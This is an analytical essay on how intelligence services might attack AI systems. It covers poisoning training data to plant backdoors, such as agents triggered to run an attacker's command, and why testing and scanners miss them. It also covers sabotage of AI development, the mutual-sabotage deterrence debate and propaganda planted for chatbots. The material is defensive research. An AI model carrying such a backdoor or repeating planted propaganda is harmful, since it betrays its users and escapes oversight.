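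It is also risky to base a war plan on a backdoor. The attacker can't easily check that it still works, and the owner may have retrained or replaced the model without knowing it was compromised. The painted mark that triggers it would have to go on hundreds of vehicles, and soldiers would wonder what it was for. An attacker can use false inputs without access to the developer, and can change them as soon as they stop working. An army is therefore more likely to encounter false inputs than a backdoor.

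### How poisoned data creates a backdoor

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text, and training adjusts its weights slightly after each mistake. If planted documents always follow a rare phrase with the same kind of text, the model learns to produce that kind of text after the phrase. The phrase hardly ever appears elsewhere, so the rest of the training doesn't undo this association, and the model's behaviour without the phrase barely changes.

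An outsider's attack can work only if the developer collects the planted text and the text gets past filters that remove spam and junk. The model then has to learn the association and keep it through post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Finally, the trigger has to reach the finished model. Banerjee and Aarne call this a "spray and pray" operation because the attacker can't control what happens to the text after publishing it.

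Getting text into the training data may be the easier part. Earlier research looked mostly at established sources such as Wikipedia. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that text can also be planted in the discussion sections of ordinary websites, and they developed a way to estimate how much of it survives collection and filtering.

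Post-training data is mostly private, so an attacker usually needs an insider or a compromised supplier to reach it. Either could look at the developer's filters and design the poison to get past them. Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet this data less carefully than text from the web, because they worry more about strangers than about their own staff and contractors. A drone's training images are also likely to be private, so a service that wanted the drone to ignore a painted mark would have to recruit someone or break in.

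### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data. That requirement would have protected large models, because even a tenth of a per cent of their data is an enormous amount of text. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data.

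The trigger was harmless and only made a model produce gibberish. A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough to plant it, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the training data. The same pattern held when the team planted backdoors during fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on an existing model. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

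Banerjee and Aarne go beyond the evidence when they take the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison language models "of any size". Moonshot's Kimi K3 has over 200 times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiment. The trend might continue to that scale, but nobody has published a test of it.

Gibberish is also of little use for sabotage, since any user would notice it. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it straight after the first stage of training. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training, or whether a more complicated behaviour would need more documents. They also planted a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, and it slowly weakened as they continued training the model on clean text.

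### Does a backdoor survive the rest of training?

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined both open questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and turned them into agents that operate a computer. They poisoned only the first stage of training and kept three later stages clean. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command on the user's machine, which would be far more useful to a service than making it produce gibberish.

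The backdoor survived. The team gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted a success if the backdoor worked at least once. With a trigger that would occur naturally on the target's own computers, it worked on 92.7 per cent of prompts in the largest model, 51.9 per cent in the middle one and 13.1 per cent in the smallest. With a rare trigger that the attacker would have to slip in, it worked on only 10.5 per cent in the largest model. This measure suits an attacker who gets many tries, but is less informative about a backdoor that has to work on one particular day.

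Hu and colleagues also used many more poisoned documents. Their main runs used about 500,000 short ones, or 0.1 per cent of the training data. In a single training run with 2,500, the backdoor with the rare trigger worked on only 1.4 per cent of prompts. So 250 documents may be enough to make a model produce gibberish, but the evidence so far suggests that a useful and reliable backdoor takes many more. However, success rose with model size in every version of the experiment. If that trend continues, frontier models could be more vulnerable than these small ones, but Hu and colleagues could not test this.

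A backdoor doesn't always survive further training. In another experiment, reported in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor during fine-tuning that worked on over 90 per cent of triggered prompts. A clean round of preference training, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others, then deactivated it. The two experiments differed in the behaviour, the trigger and the stage of the attack, so they don't contradict each other. Together, they mean that neither the developer nor an attacker who knows little about the developer's methods can be sure whether a backdoor will survive.

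### Who would do it?

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model's integrity into model sabotage, which makes the model less capable or less efficient, and model subversion, which makes it serve the attacker's interests. They list three forms of subversion: a general ideological slant, a backdoor, and a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to advance someone's interests without needing a trigger. By their definitions, the drone that ignores marked vehicles has been subverted, though its owner would experience the failure as sabotage.

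The paper rates states as the most likely attackers because they have strong incentives, large resources and a record of similar operations against nuclear programmes and industrial control systems. It rates insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely, and leaves criminals off the list of main threats because tampering with a model earns little compared with ransomware.

Triton, malware that investigators found at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, attacked the equipment that shuts the plant down in an emergency. The US Treasury later imposed sanctions on a Russian state research institute over it. But Triton is evidence of what states do to industrial machinery, not to AI systems. The one attack on a working AI model that Banerjee and Aarne cite was by a lone security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who planted text in public code repositories. They report that DeepSeek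 trained its R1 model on this text, and that this let users bypass the model's safeguards. Their source is an account Pliny co-wrote.

Nobody has publicly confirmed a state backdoor in a deployed AI model, so the rating is a judgement about motive and ability rather than a count of attacks. Banerjee and Aarne themselves think states are currently unlikely to bother with simple model sabotage, because the United States and China are not in an urgent race and weapons development doesn't yet depend on AI. They expect this to change. Their first reason may already be out of date, since the US director of national intelligence spoke of a race after Alfozan's arrest.

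The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence of safety, since a good backdoor stays hidden until its owner uses it. But states also have reasons to hold back, because a failed attempt could expose them to retaliation and many of the systems worth disabling in a war are only now entering service.

### DeepSeek's insecure code

The nearest thing to a suspected case concerns DeepSeek. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes how the American security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek's R1 model 50 programming tasks and varied the description of the customer. With no added description, 19 per cent of the model's answers contained security flaws. When the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2 per cent. The code was also significantly less secure when the prompt mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual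 movement banned in China. For Falun Gong, the model refused to write any code 45 per cent of the time, while Western models almost always complied.

The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. CrowdStrike tested 121 versions of the prompt and collected 250 answers for each, so 27.2 per cent means 68 flawed answers, compared with about 48 in the baseline. A rise that large would happen by luck less than 2 per cent of the time, but with 120 versions compared with the baseline, luck alone should produce about two such rises. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked out its worst examples, because it gave no figures for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general. Another language model graded the answers, though it agreed with a human 91 per cent of the time on a sample of 85.

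If the effect is real, it could be a backdoor. Chinese intelligence has long spied on the people who would get the worse code, and a flaw in a program looks like an ordinary mistake. Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, said the research showed that the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal" against American security.

CrowdStrike didn't draw that conclusion, and Uren thought LaHood's comments were not entirely justified on technical grounds. The company said it lacked the information to determine the cause but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Training the model to do this may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, which may then have made its work for them worse. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this kind of side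 effect, where training on one narrow subject makes a model behave badly on others.

The flaws are better explained as a side effect than as sabotage. A saboteur would want flaws that he could recognise and exploit, but in one of CrowdStrike's examples the program wasn't valid code, so the customer would probably have noticed before using it. He also wouldn't want the model to refuse nearly half the requests from one of the groups he was targeting, because that would draw attention to it. He would gain little from a trigger that raised the rate of flaws from a fifth to a quarter.

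The cause matters less to the customer. A Uyghur organisation that used the code would be easier to hack whether or not the flaws were deliberate, and a Chinese service could exploit a weakness it had not created. To investigate the cause, researchers could check whether the trigger repeatedly produces the same exploitable flaw, which would suggest design, or a mix of different errors.

### Why testing can miss a backdoor

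Testers usually check a model by giving it many questions and looking at the answers. This works well for detecting a general loss of quality, but it is nearly useless against a good backdoor, because testers would have to hit on the trigger by chance. There are 125 trillion possible three-word phrases in a vocabulary of 50,000 words. Trying them all at a million tests a second would take about four years, and the trigger might be an image or a situation instead of a phrase.

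Standard scores don't help detect poisoning either. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on a set of common benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean model. On ordinary requests for computer commands, the poisoned models never produced the attacker's command.

A defender with access to the weights can do better. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner based on three regularities that the company's researchers found in backdoored models. The models tend to repeat pieces of the text that poisoned them. A trigger changes the pattern of attention inside the model and makes its output unusually predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor behaviour, which makes the search much shorter. The scanner collects text that the model has memorised, looks for suspicious strings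 in it and ranks them.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, on backdoors with a fixed response, the scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of one in five could still pass that test by luck. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and Microsoft warns that the scanner works less well when the response varies, as it would if the backdoor made a model write insecure code. The scanner may also do badly on triggers that aren't fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of waiting for memorised text to appear, using a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples had anything to do with Harry Potter.

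In a larger comparison, *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the defender had the weights and knew what behaviour to worry about. Even so, automated searches never found the real trigger, only phrases that would get past the model's safeguards with or without the backdoor. Testing a list of about 24,000 candidates did identify the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. This shows that a defender could recognise a trigger after coming across it, which is much easier than finding it.

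Some researchers look for the trigger in the model's weights, without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered part of the trigger from all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, but found that an attacker who knew the detection rule could train a model to defeat it. A foreign service would presumably learn such rules from published papers before planting a backdoor.

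Another approach is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at the French institute Inria used internal features of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters to separate prompts with a trigger from prompts without one almost perfectly. But they already knew the triggers, and the features that detected a trigger did not necessarily control what the model did next. Other researchers have trained simple detectors that spot when a backdoored test model is about to misbehave, even if its trigger is unknown. An owner could run such a detector while the model was in use, but it would give a warning only once the attack had begun.

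### Records, signatures and limits on action

Defenders can also try to prevent the tampering, or at least make it traceable. They can keep a record, known as data provenance, of where each piece of training data came from, when the developer collected it and what anyone did to it afterwards. If someone finds a backdoor, investigators can use the record to trace its source and see which other models trained on the same material. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest planting known bad samples to check that the filters still catch them.

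Filters make a backdoor harder to plant, but they don't stop the attacker. If a backdoor needs 250 malicious documents to get through and a filter catches 99.9 per cent of all such documents, the attacker has to publish 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that this would still be only about 0.0003 per cent of the training text of a very large model. But publishing that many would be a much bigger operation and more likely to leave traces. Stricter filters throw away more good text, which makes the model worse.

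Signed builds protect the finished model. The developer computes a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs it. Anyone who runs the model can then check that it is the version the developer approved, which reveals whether someone has swapped in an altered copy. The check doesn't detect poisoned training data, because the developer will unknowingly sign the poisoned model. It also doesn't work well during training, because the weights change constantly and there is no fixed version to compare against.

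Hu and colleagues think the most practical defence is to check an agent's actions before it takes them, whatever the trigger was. An owner can block dangerous commands or require a person to approve them. This suits software agents, because their backdoors have to produce an action that a monitor can detect. It is much less useful for a drone that ignores an enemy vehicle, because there is no action to block.

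For that kind of failure, the owner needs to check the system's output against another sensor, a person or a different model. This is also one of the few defences that work against false inputs, which don't alter the model. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy AI systems from several developers and use them to check one another. That would help if a service had recruited an engineer at one company, but less if it had planted its text on the public web, where all the developers may have collected it.

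## Would sabotaging a rival's AI development work?

An intelligence service might sabotage a rival's AI development to delay its next frontier model. A six-month delay would give the service's own country six more months to catch up or to prepare for whatever the model could do, whereas spoiling a drone's recognition system damages only one product. The service could target several kinds of things to cause a delay.

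| Target | What a saboteur could do | How the developer recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Crash it, or quietly corrupt it | Restarts from a saved copy |
| Chips | Tamper with them before delivery, or disrupt the factories | Waits for replacements |
| Power and cooling | Hack the controls, or cut the grid connection | Repairs or replaces the equipment |
| Data centre | Burn or bomb it | Rebuilds it, or moves the work elsewhere |
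| Key staff | Recruit, frighten or kill them | Promotes or hires others |

Crashing a training run achieves little, because developers save copies of the weights at frequent intervals and can resume from the latest one. Meta reported in 2024 that it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day, while training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips. The system still spent more than 90 per cent of the time training, so a saboteur who caused one more interruption a day would hardly have slowed it.

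Subtle sabotage could set the developer back much more. Suppose an intruder alters the calculations slightly, so that the model learns less than it should, and the engineers take two months to notice. They then have to work out when the trouble began, restore a copy of the model saved before then and repeat two months of work. Ordinary breakdowns help hide the sabotage, because engineers will suspect a faulty chip or their own mistake before a spy. But the intruder has to limit the damage he does each day, or they will start looking sooner.

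Saved copies are no help with burnt-out equipment. Large electrical transformers, for example, can take two years or more to replace.

### What Stuxnet achieved

The best-documented case of quiet sabotage against an advanced technical programme is Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. It changed the centrifuges' speed until some broke, while the operators' screens showed nothing unusual. Security researchers discovered it in June 2010. Journalists, relying largely on unnamed officials, have attributed it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has acknowledged responsibility.

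The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated in 2010 that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of the nearly 9,000 centrifuges at the plant. David Sanger of The New York Times reported in 2012 that internal American estimates put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at 18 months to two years, and that some experts were sceptical. The following year the researcher Ivanka Barzashka argued in the *RUSI Journal* that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown during the period. Experts disagreed about whether the delay was two years or close to nothing, even though both sides could use international inspectors' counts of centrifuges. An intelligence service that had sabotaged an AI developer would have no inspectors' reports to check.

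Stuxnet's makers had probably begun work by 2005, so they spent at least four years preparing an attack that delayed Iran by two years even on the higher estimate. That was worthwhile against a plant that used the same model of centrifuge throughout that time. A frontier AI developer replaces most of its chips and software within four years, so a saboteur's tools would become outdated. The Iranians also had to build new centrifuges from materials they struggled to import, whereas an AI developer can restore its software from a copy in an afternoon.

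Covert sabotage did not stop Iran from enriching uranium. In April 2021 an explosion, widely attributed to Israel's foreign intelligence service, cut the power at the Natanz enrichment plant and damaged thousands of centrifuges. Within days Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, closer to weapons grade than ever before. American bombers attacked Natanz and two other sites in June 2025. Even then, a leaked American intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, while US officials claimed it was two years.

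### What three months is worth

The value of a delay depends on how far apart the rivals are. If a developer is one month ahead of the saboteur's country, a three-month setback puts it two months behind. But if it is a year ahead, it is still nine months ahead after the setback. The saboteur would need three more successes of the same size to close the gap, and the company would by then be looking for whoever was responsible.

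Delaying one company may also do little to slow its country. Suppose the three best American developers are spaced a month apart and the best Chinese developer is four months behind the leader.

| Developers set back by three months | American lead afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 4 months |
| The leader | 3 months |
| The best two | 2 months |
| All three | 1 month |

Sabotaging only the leader cuts the American lead by one month, because the second company then becomes the leader. To cut it by the full three months, the service has to succeed against all three companies at about the same time, since the discovery of one operation would alert the other companies.

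A state that is behind in AI could narrow the gap by stealing the leader's model instead of sabotaging its development. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to, and so stay competitive even if its own industry fell behind. Sabotage makes more sense for a state that lacks the chips to use a stolen model, or that fears the rival's model will be dangerous no matter who controls it.

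In these calculations, every month of progress has equal value. If AI systems began doing AI research by themselves, a few months might matter far more than they do today.

### The case for mutual sabotage

This possibility is central to the best-known argument about AI sabotage, *Superintelligence Strategy*. Its authors are Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025): Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They are concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call their idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. The argument goes roughly like this:

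1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence could dominate its rivals, so they would regard its project as a threat to their survival.
2. The rivals would see the project coming.
3. They could disable it, beginning with covert sabotage and moving up, if they had to, through open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres.
4. Because every state would expect this, none would race for dominance.

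Hendrycks and colleagues think that states are already in this position, and want them to make it more stable by discussing which projects they would find intolerable and by building data centres away from cities.

The first premise is the hardest to test. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment gives one country control over the rest. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a country might pull far ahead through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research fully autonomously. Present trends fit Mazarr's view better, since the best Chinese models are only months behind. But present trends can't refute Hendrycks and Khoja's argument, because it is about a possible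 change in those trends.

### Could a rival see it in time?

Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies can count data centres from satellite photographs but may not be able to tell how good the models inside are. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025 partly because its developers relied on better algorithms rather than more chips. A state might also see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake this for an attempt to build superintelligence.

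False alarms would be common even for a good intelligence service. As an invented example, suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a rival is about to pull far ahead. The service would detect this nine times out of ten, but would also have a 10 per cent chance of raising a false alarm in any year when it wasn't happening. About two-thirds of its alarms would then be false. The same problem arises whenever an event is rare enough, because most alarms will be false even if the test is accurate.

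A saboteur may also have too little time to act. Deterrence of this kind assumes that outsiders can monitor AI progress and interrupt it before a smarter-than-human system exists, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025) from MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's David Abecassis argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give it months to years, which would leave plenty of time to act. That would be enough for a service that already had a foothold in the right data centre, but one starting from scratch would need about a year for an operation rated standard on RAND's scale, and might well be too late.

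Hendrycks and Khoja also say that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without their proposals. That is true, but a state will suffer more from poor visibility if it plans to attack based on what it sees than if it plans to wait.

### Would the damage last?

Wildeford and Delaney object that a developer can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its training to another one. The best evidence on this comes from a military attack rather than intelligence work. On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began striking Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and an explosion nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud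 provider of Amazon's size. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it hosted work for the US military. Amazon declined to comment on that claim.

Amazon groups its data centres so that customers can carry on if they lose one site. The drones knocked out two of the three in the Emirates, which disrupted several banks and payment companies. The water used to put out the fires did further damage. More than six months later, the sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (Geo News, 2026) reports that Amazon could not restart several sites. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some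 customers lost data permanently.

So rebuilding can take longer than the lead a rival is trying to erase, though repairs in a war zone are probably slower than they would be in Texas. But Amazon told customers to switch to its data centres in other regions, and a frontier developer could move a training run the same way if it kept saved copies elsewhere. It could also use chips that now serve paying customers, in which case the attack would hurt its revenue more than its research.

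The Gulf sites were ordinary cloud facilities. Data centres for AI tend to be far larger, which makes them easier to hit, and they cost at least $50 billion per gigawatt of capacity. Emirati officials have suggested building underground. Hendrycks and Khoja think that the largest data centres give off too much heat for this to be easy, and that any serious effort to protect them would take time and money away from the AI race.

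### Red lines and escalation

AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem" because if a rival's models improve a little every month, no particular month looks like the time to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose intelligence recursion as the line a rival must not cross, and they argue that a vague line can still deter. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a military response, yet nobody has taken the grid down.

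The comparison makes their argument look stronger than it is. An attack on a power grid is plainly hostile, so anyone considering one knows he is taking a risk, even if he doesn't know how big it is. But a company that lets its AI systems do a little more of its research each month may sincerely believe it is doing nothing hostile.

A state that attacked might not be able to keep the conflict small. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out that America's 2018 nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to America's efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Even without them, its drones disabled data centres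 in two neighbouring countries for months.

Covert sabotage carries less risk of war because the victim may not realise that anyone is responsible. But if the victim blames its own engineers, the sabotage doesn't serve as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, and a developer can indeed fear another attack without knowing who carried out the first, but it has to know that there was an attack. A service therefore has to choose between quiet methods, which are best for delay, and obvious ones, which are best for deterrence.

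### Would the threat stop a race?

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), raises perhaps the most awkward objection. A state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to a threat of sabotage or ignores the threat and is attacked, so it might as well carry on. Even if the chance of sabotage were 90 per cent, carrying on would give it a 10 per cent chance of success, while stopping would give it none.

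The outcomes aren't quite the same, because a state that stops early saves the cost of the data centres and avoids the risk of a wider war. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threat could still be useful against a state determined to race, which would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less alarming research methods. But the objection does show that stopping would be much more attractive if the other side agreed to stop as well and each could check on the other, which a threat alone doesn't provide. MAIM would then work mainly by pushing states into negotiations.

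In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers a case in which the United States leads in AI and China is the saboteur. Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, Delaney gives a 60 per cent chance that China will attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, Delaney gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three happen is therefore about 25 per cent.

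Delaney's figures also imply a 17 per cent chance that China carries out a damaging campaign of sabotage and the United States does not back down. This outcome, the worst for both countries, is two-thirds as likely as success. The underlying estimates are one analyst's judgement, and lowering each by ten percentage points would cut the chance of success to 15 per cent.

Several RAND researchers would rather make sabotage fail. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to disperse, conceal and harden their own. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour a more resilient AI industry, modelled on the Cold War measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry. If Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual, resilience is the safer course, because a rival will never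 feel it has to attack.

If he is wrong, better protection could be dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that once AI projects can resist cyberattacks and covert sabotage, a frightened rival can stop them only with missiles. For people who prefer mutual sabotage to an American race, Delaney therefore lists not pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity as a suitable policy, so that rivals can see into AI projects and disrupt them without bombs. A developer that followed this advice would also leave its weights within reach of the most capable thieves.

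## Can a service shape decisions through an AI system?

An AI system can give slightly slanted advice for years, because it still works well on nearly every subject and its users have little reason to distrust it. An intelligence service that could influence the system's answers might change what a voter believes, which supplier a ministry chooses or how an analyst judges a rival army. According to The Record, one of the FBI's two main worries about AI in 2023 was the tilting of AI software towards undesirable results.

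A service could try to shape decisions through an AI system in three ways. It could fill the web with material that models learn from or look up, get a slant built into a model before other countries adopt it, or give a model a secret loyalty to the service's government. There is far more public evidence about the first method, because anyone can ask a chatbot about Russian propaganda and count the false answers.

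### Propaganda written for machines

The best-known example is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that pose as news sites and spread pro-Kremlin material in many languages. VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed it in February 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model. The sites copy their articles from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, Axios reported in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026), an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reports that nearly 300 of the sites published 6.3 million articles in 2025.

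Researchers at the American Sunlight Project named the tactic "LLM (large language model) grooming". They described the network's aim only as a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

Propaganda can reach a chatbot's answers through training or through search. A model that learns from a false article may repeat it for as long as people use that model, but the article has to get past the developer's filters first. TildeOpen's developers removed the Pravda network's sites from their training data. Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, so a new page can affect answers almost at once. Miller points out in *AI Manipulation* that this works without tampering with the model. He counts more than 50 companies that sell a legal version of this, helping brands appear in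 chatbots' answers.

Blocking known propaganda sites stops helping once other sources repeat what they publish. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had regularly cited Pravda sites, and developers use Wikipedia to train models.

Some Russian propagandists want to influence AI. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who works in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* describes leaked documents that Bloomberg reviewed in June 2026. The documents, from a Moscow firm under sanctions called the Social Design Agency, set out a plan to create Wikipedia-style reference sites and fake think tanks to shape what AI systems treat as reliable.

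This is evidence of intent but not of success. *LLMs grooming or data voids* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) notes that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

### A third of answers, or a twentieth?

Sadeghi and Blachez (March 2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims 33 per cent of the time. This audit, also by NewsGuard, tested 10 chatbots on 15 claims, according to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media.

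The following month, Alyukov and colleagues put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeating each question from Britain and Switzerland to collect 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 per cent) backed a false claim, and 34 (8 per cent) contained a link to one of the network's sites.

Much of the difference comes from the wording of the questions. According to Marchl and colleagues, NewsGuard tests each claim with three prompts: a neutral question, a question that assumes the claim is true, and a request written as if by someone trying to generate misinformation. Alyukov and colleagues asked only plain yes-or-no questions, such as "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" If the March audit used NewsGuard's usual mix, a third of its prompts imitated a user who wanted to produce misinformation, and such a user is unlikely to be misled by the answers.

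*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study of 300 chatbot answers for the research organisation ISD, tested whether the wording of a question affects which sources chatbots cite. The chatbots cited sources that ISD attributed to the Russian state in 11 per cent of answers to neutral questions, 18 per cent for biased ones and 24 per cent for malicious ones. DeepSeek cited the Strategic Culture Foundation, which ISD links to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

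The subject of the question matters too. When Alyukov and colleagues asked about widely reported matters, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, no chatbot linked to a Pravda site. All 34 links came in answers about details the mainstream press had barely covered. The average also depends on which chatbots are tested. Microsoft's Copilot produced 28 of the 34 links, and in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, error rates ranged from 10 per cent for Claude to 57 per cent for Inflection's chatbot, according to The Decoder.

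The lower figure is the better guide to what ordinary users see, but it is imprecise because asking 13 questions 32 times each is a much smaller test than asking 416 different questions. The higher figure is also weak evidence about the Pravda network in particular, because chatbots repeat many falsehoods unrelated to it. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated more than 28 per cent of false claims about the news in general.

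Alyukov and colleagues blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a chatbot uses whatever it finds. They argue that if the Pravda network were trying to exploit these gaps, it would concentrate on obscure subjects instead of copying everything. That is a fair point about the network, but a service can also create a data void by inventing a story, since at first nobody else will have written about it.

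Marchl and colleagues found that in April 2026 Claude confirmed an invented report, citing a Pravda site, that 450 Ukrainians were dying every month trying to cross the Tisza river into Hungary. Ukrainian officials had counted 70 deaths on all the country's borders in four years. However, the question put to Claude was worded as if the false figure were true.

Data voids, which are topics with little published information, are more useful for influencing particular decisions than for swaying public opinion. Thousands of journalists have written about whether NATO is fighting in Ukraine, but an official who asks an AI system whether a small port operator pays its debts may get an answer based on three web pages, two of which a foreign service could have written.

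### What the 2026 tests found

A study for the British think tank Demos tested models from five companies on claims published by a fake human rights group set up by the founder of Russia's Wagner mercenaries. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6 per cent of answers treated the claims in ways that could serve Russian propaganda, while 52 per cent rejected or debunked them. OpenAI objected that the study had used a retired model that was never available in ChatGPT.

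Another study, *AI Amplified Narratives* (2026) by the American think tank FDD, looked at how often chatbots cite state-aligned media on global conflicts. Its headline figure was 57 per cent, according to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026).

| Test | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | Repeats a Pravda network falsehood | 33 per cent |
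| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Backs a false claim | 5 per cent |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | Cites a source attributed to the Russian state | 18 per cent |
| FDD, March 2026 | Contains state-aligned propaganda | 57 per cent |
| Marchl and colleagues, April 2026 | Claude repeats a pro-Kremlin falsehood to a typical user | 15 per cent |
| Demos, July 2026 | Could serve a sanctioned outlet's propaganda | 16.6 per cent |

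These figures can't establish a trend, because each test counted something different. Even the one comparison over time is weak. NewsGuard said that Claude had become more vulnerable because the share of its answers citing Russian state-affiliated sources had risen from 4 per cent in earlier audits to 15 per cent. But 15 per cent is three answers out of 20, and at the old rate about one audit in 20 would have three or more such answers by chance.

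The most reassuring result is from NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026), which found that chatbots did surprisingly well on 30 questions based on recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. The AI summaries above search results were less reliable, though this varied by product. None of these tests measured whether anyone believed the answers.

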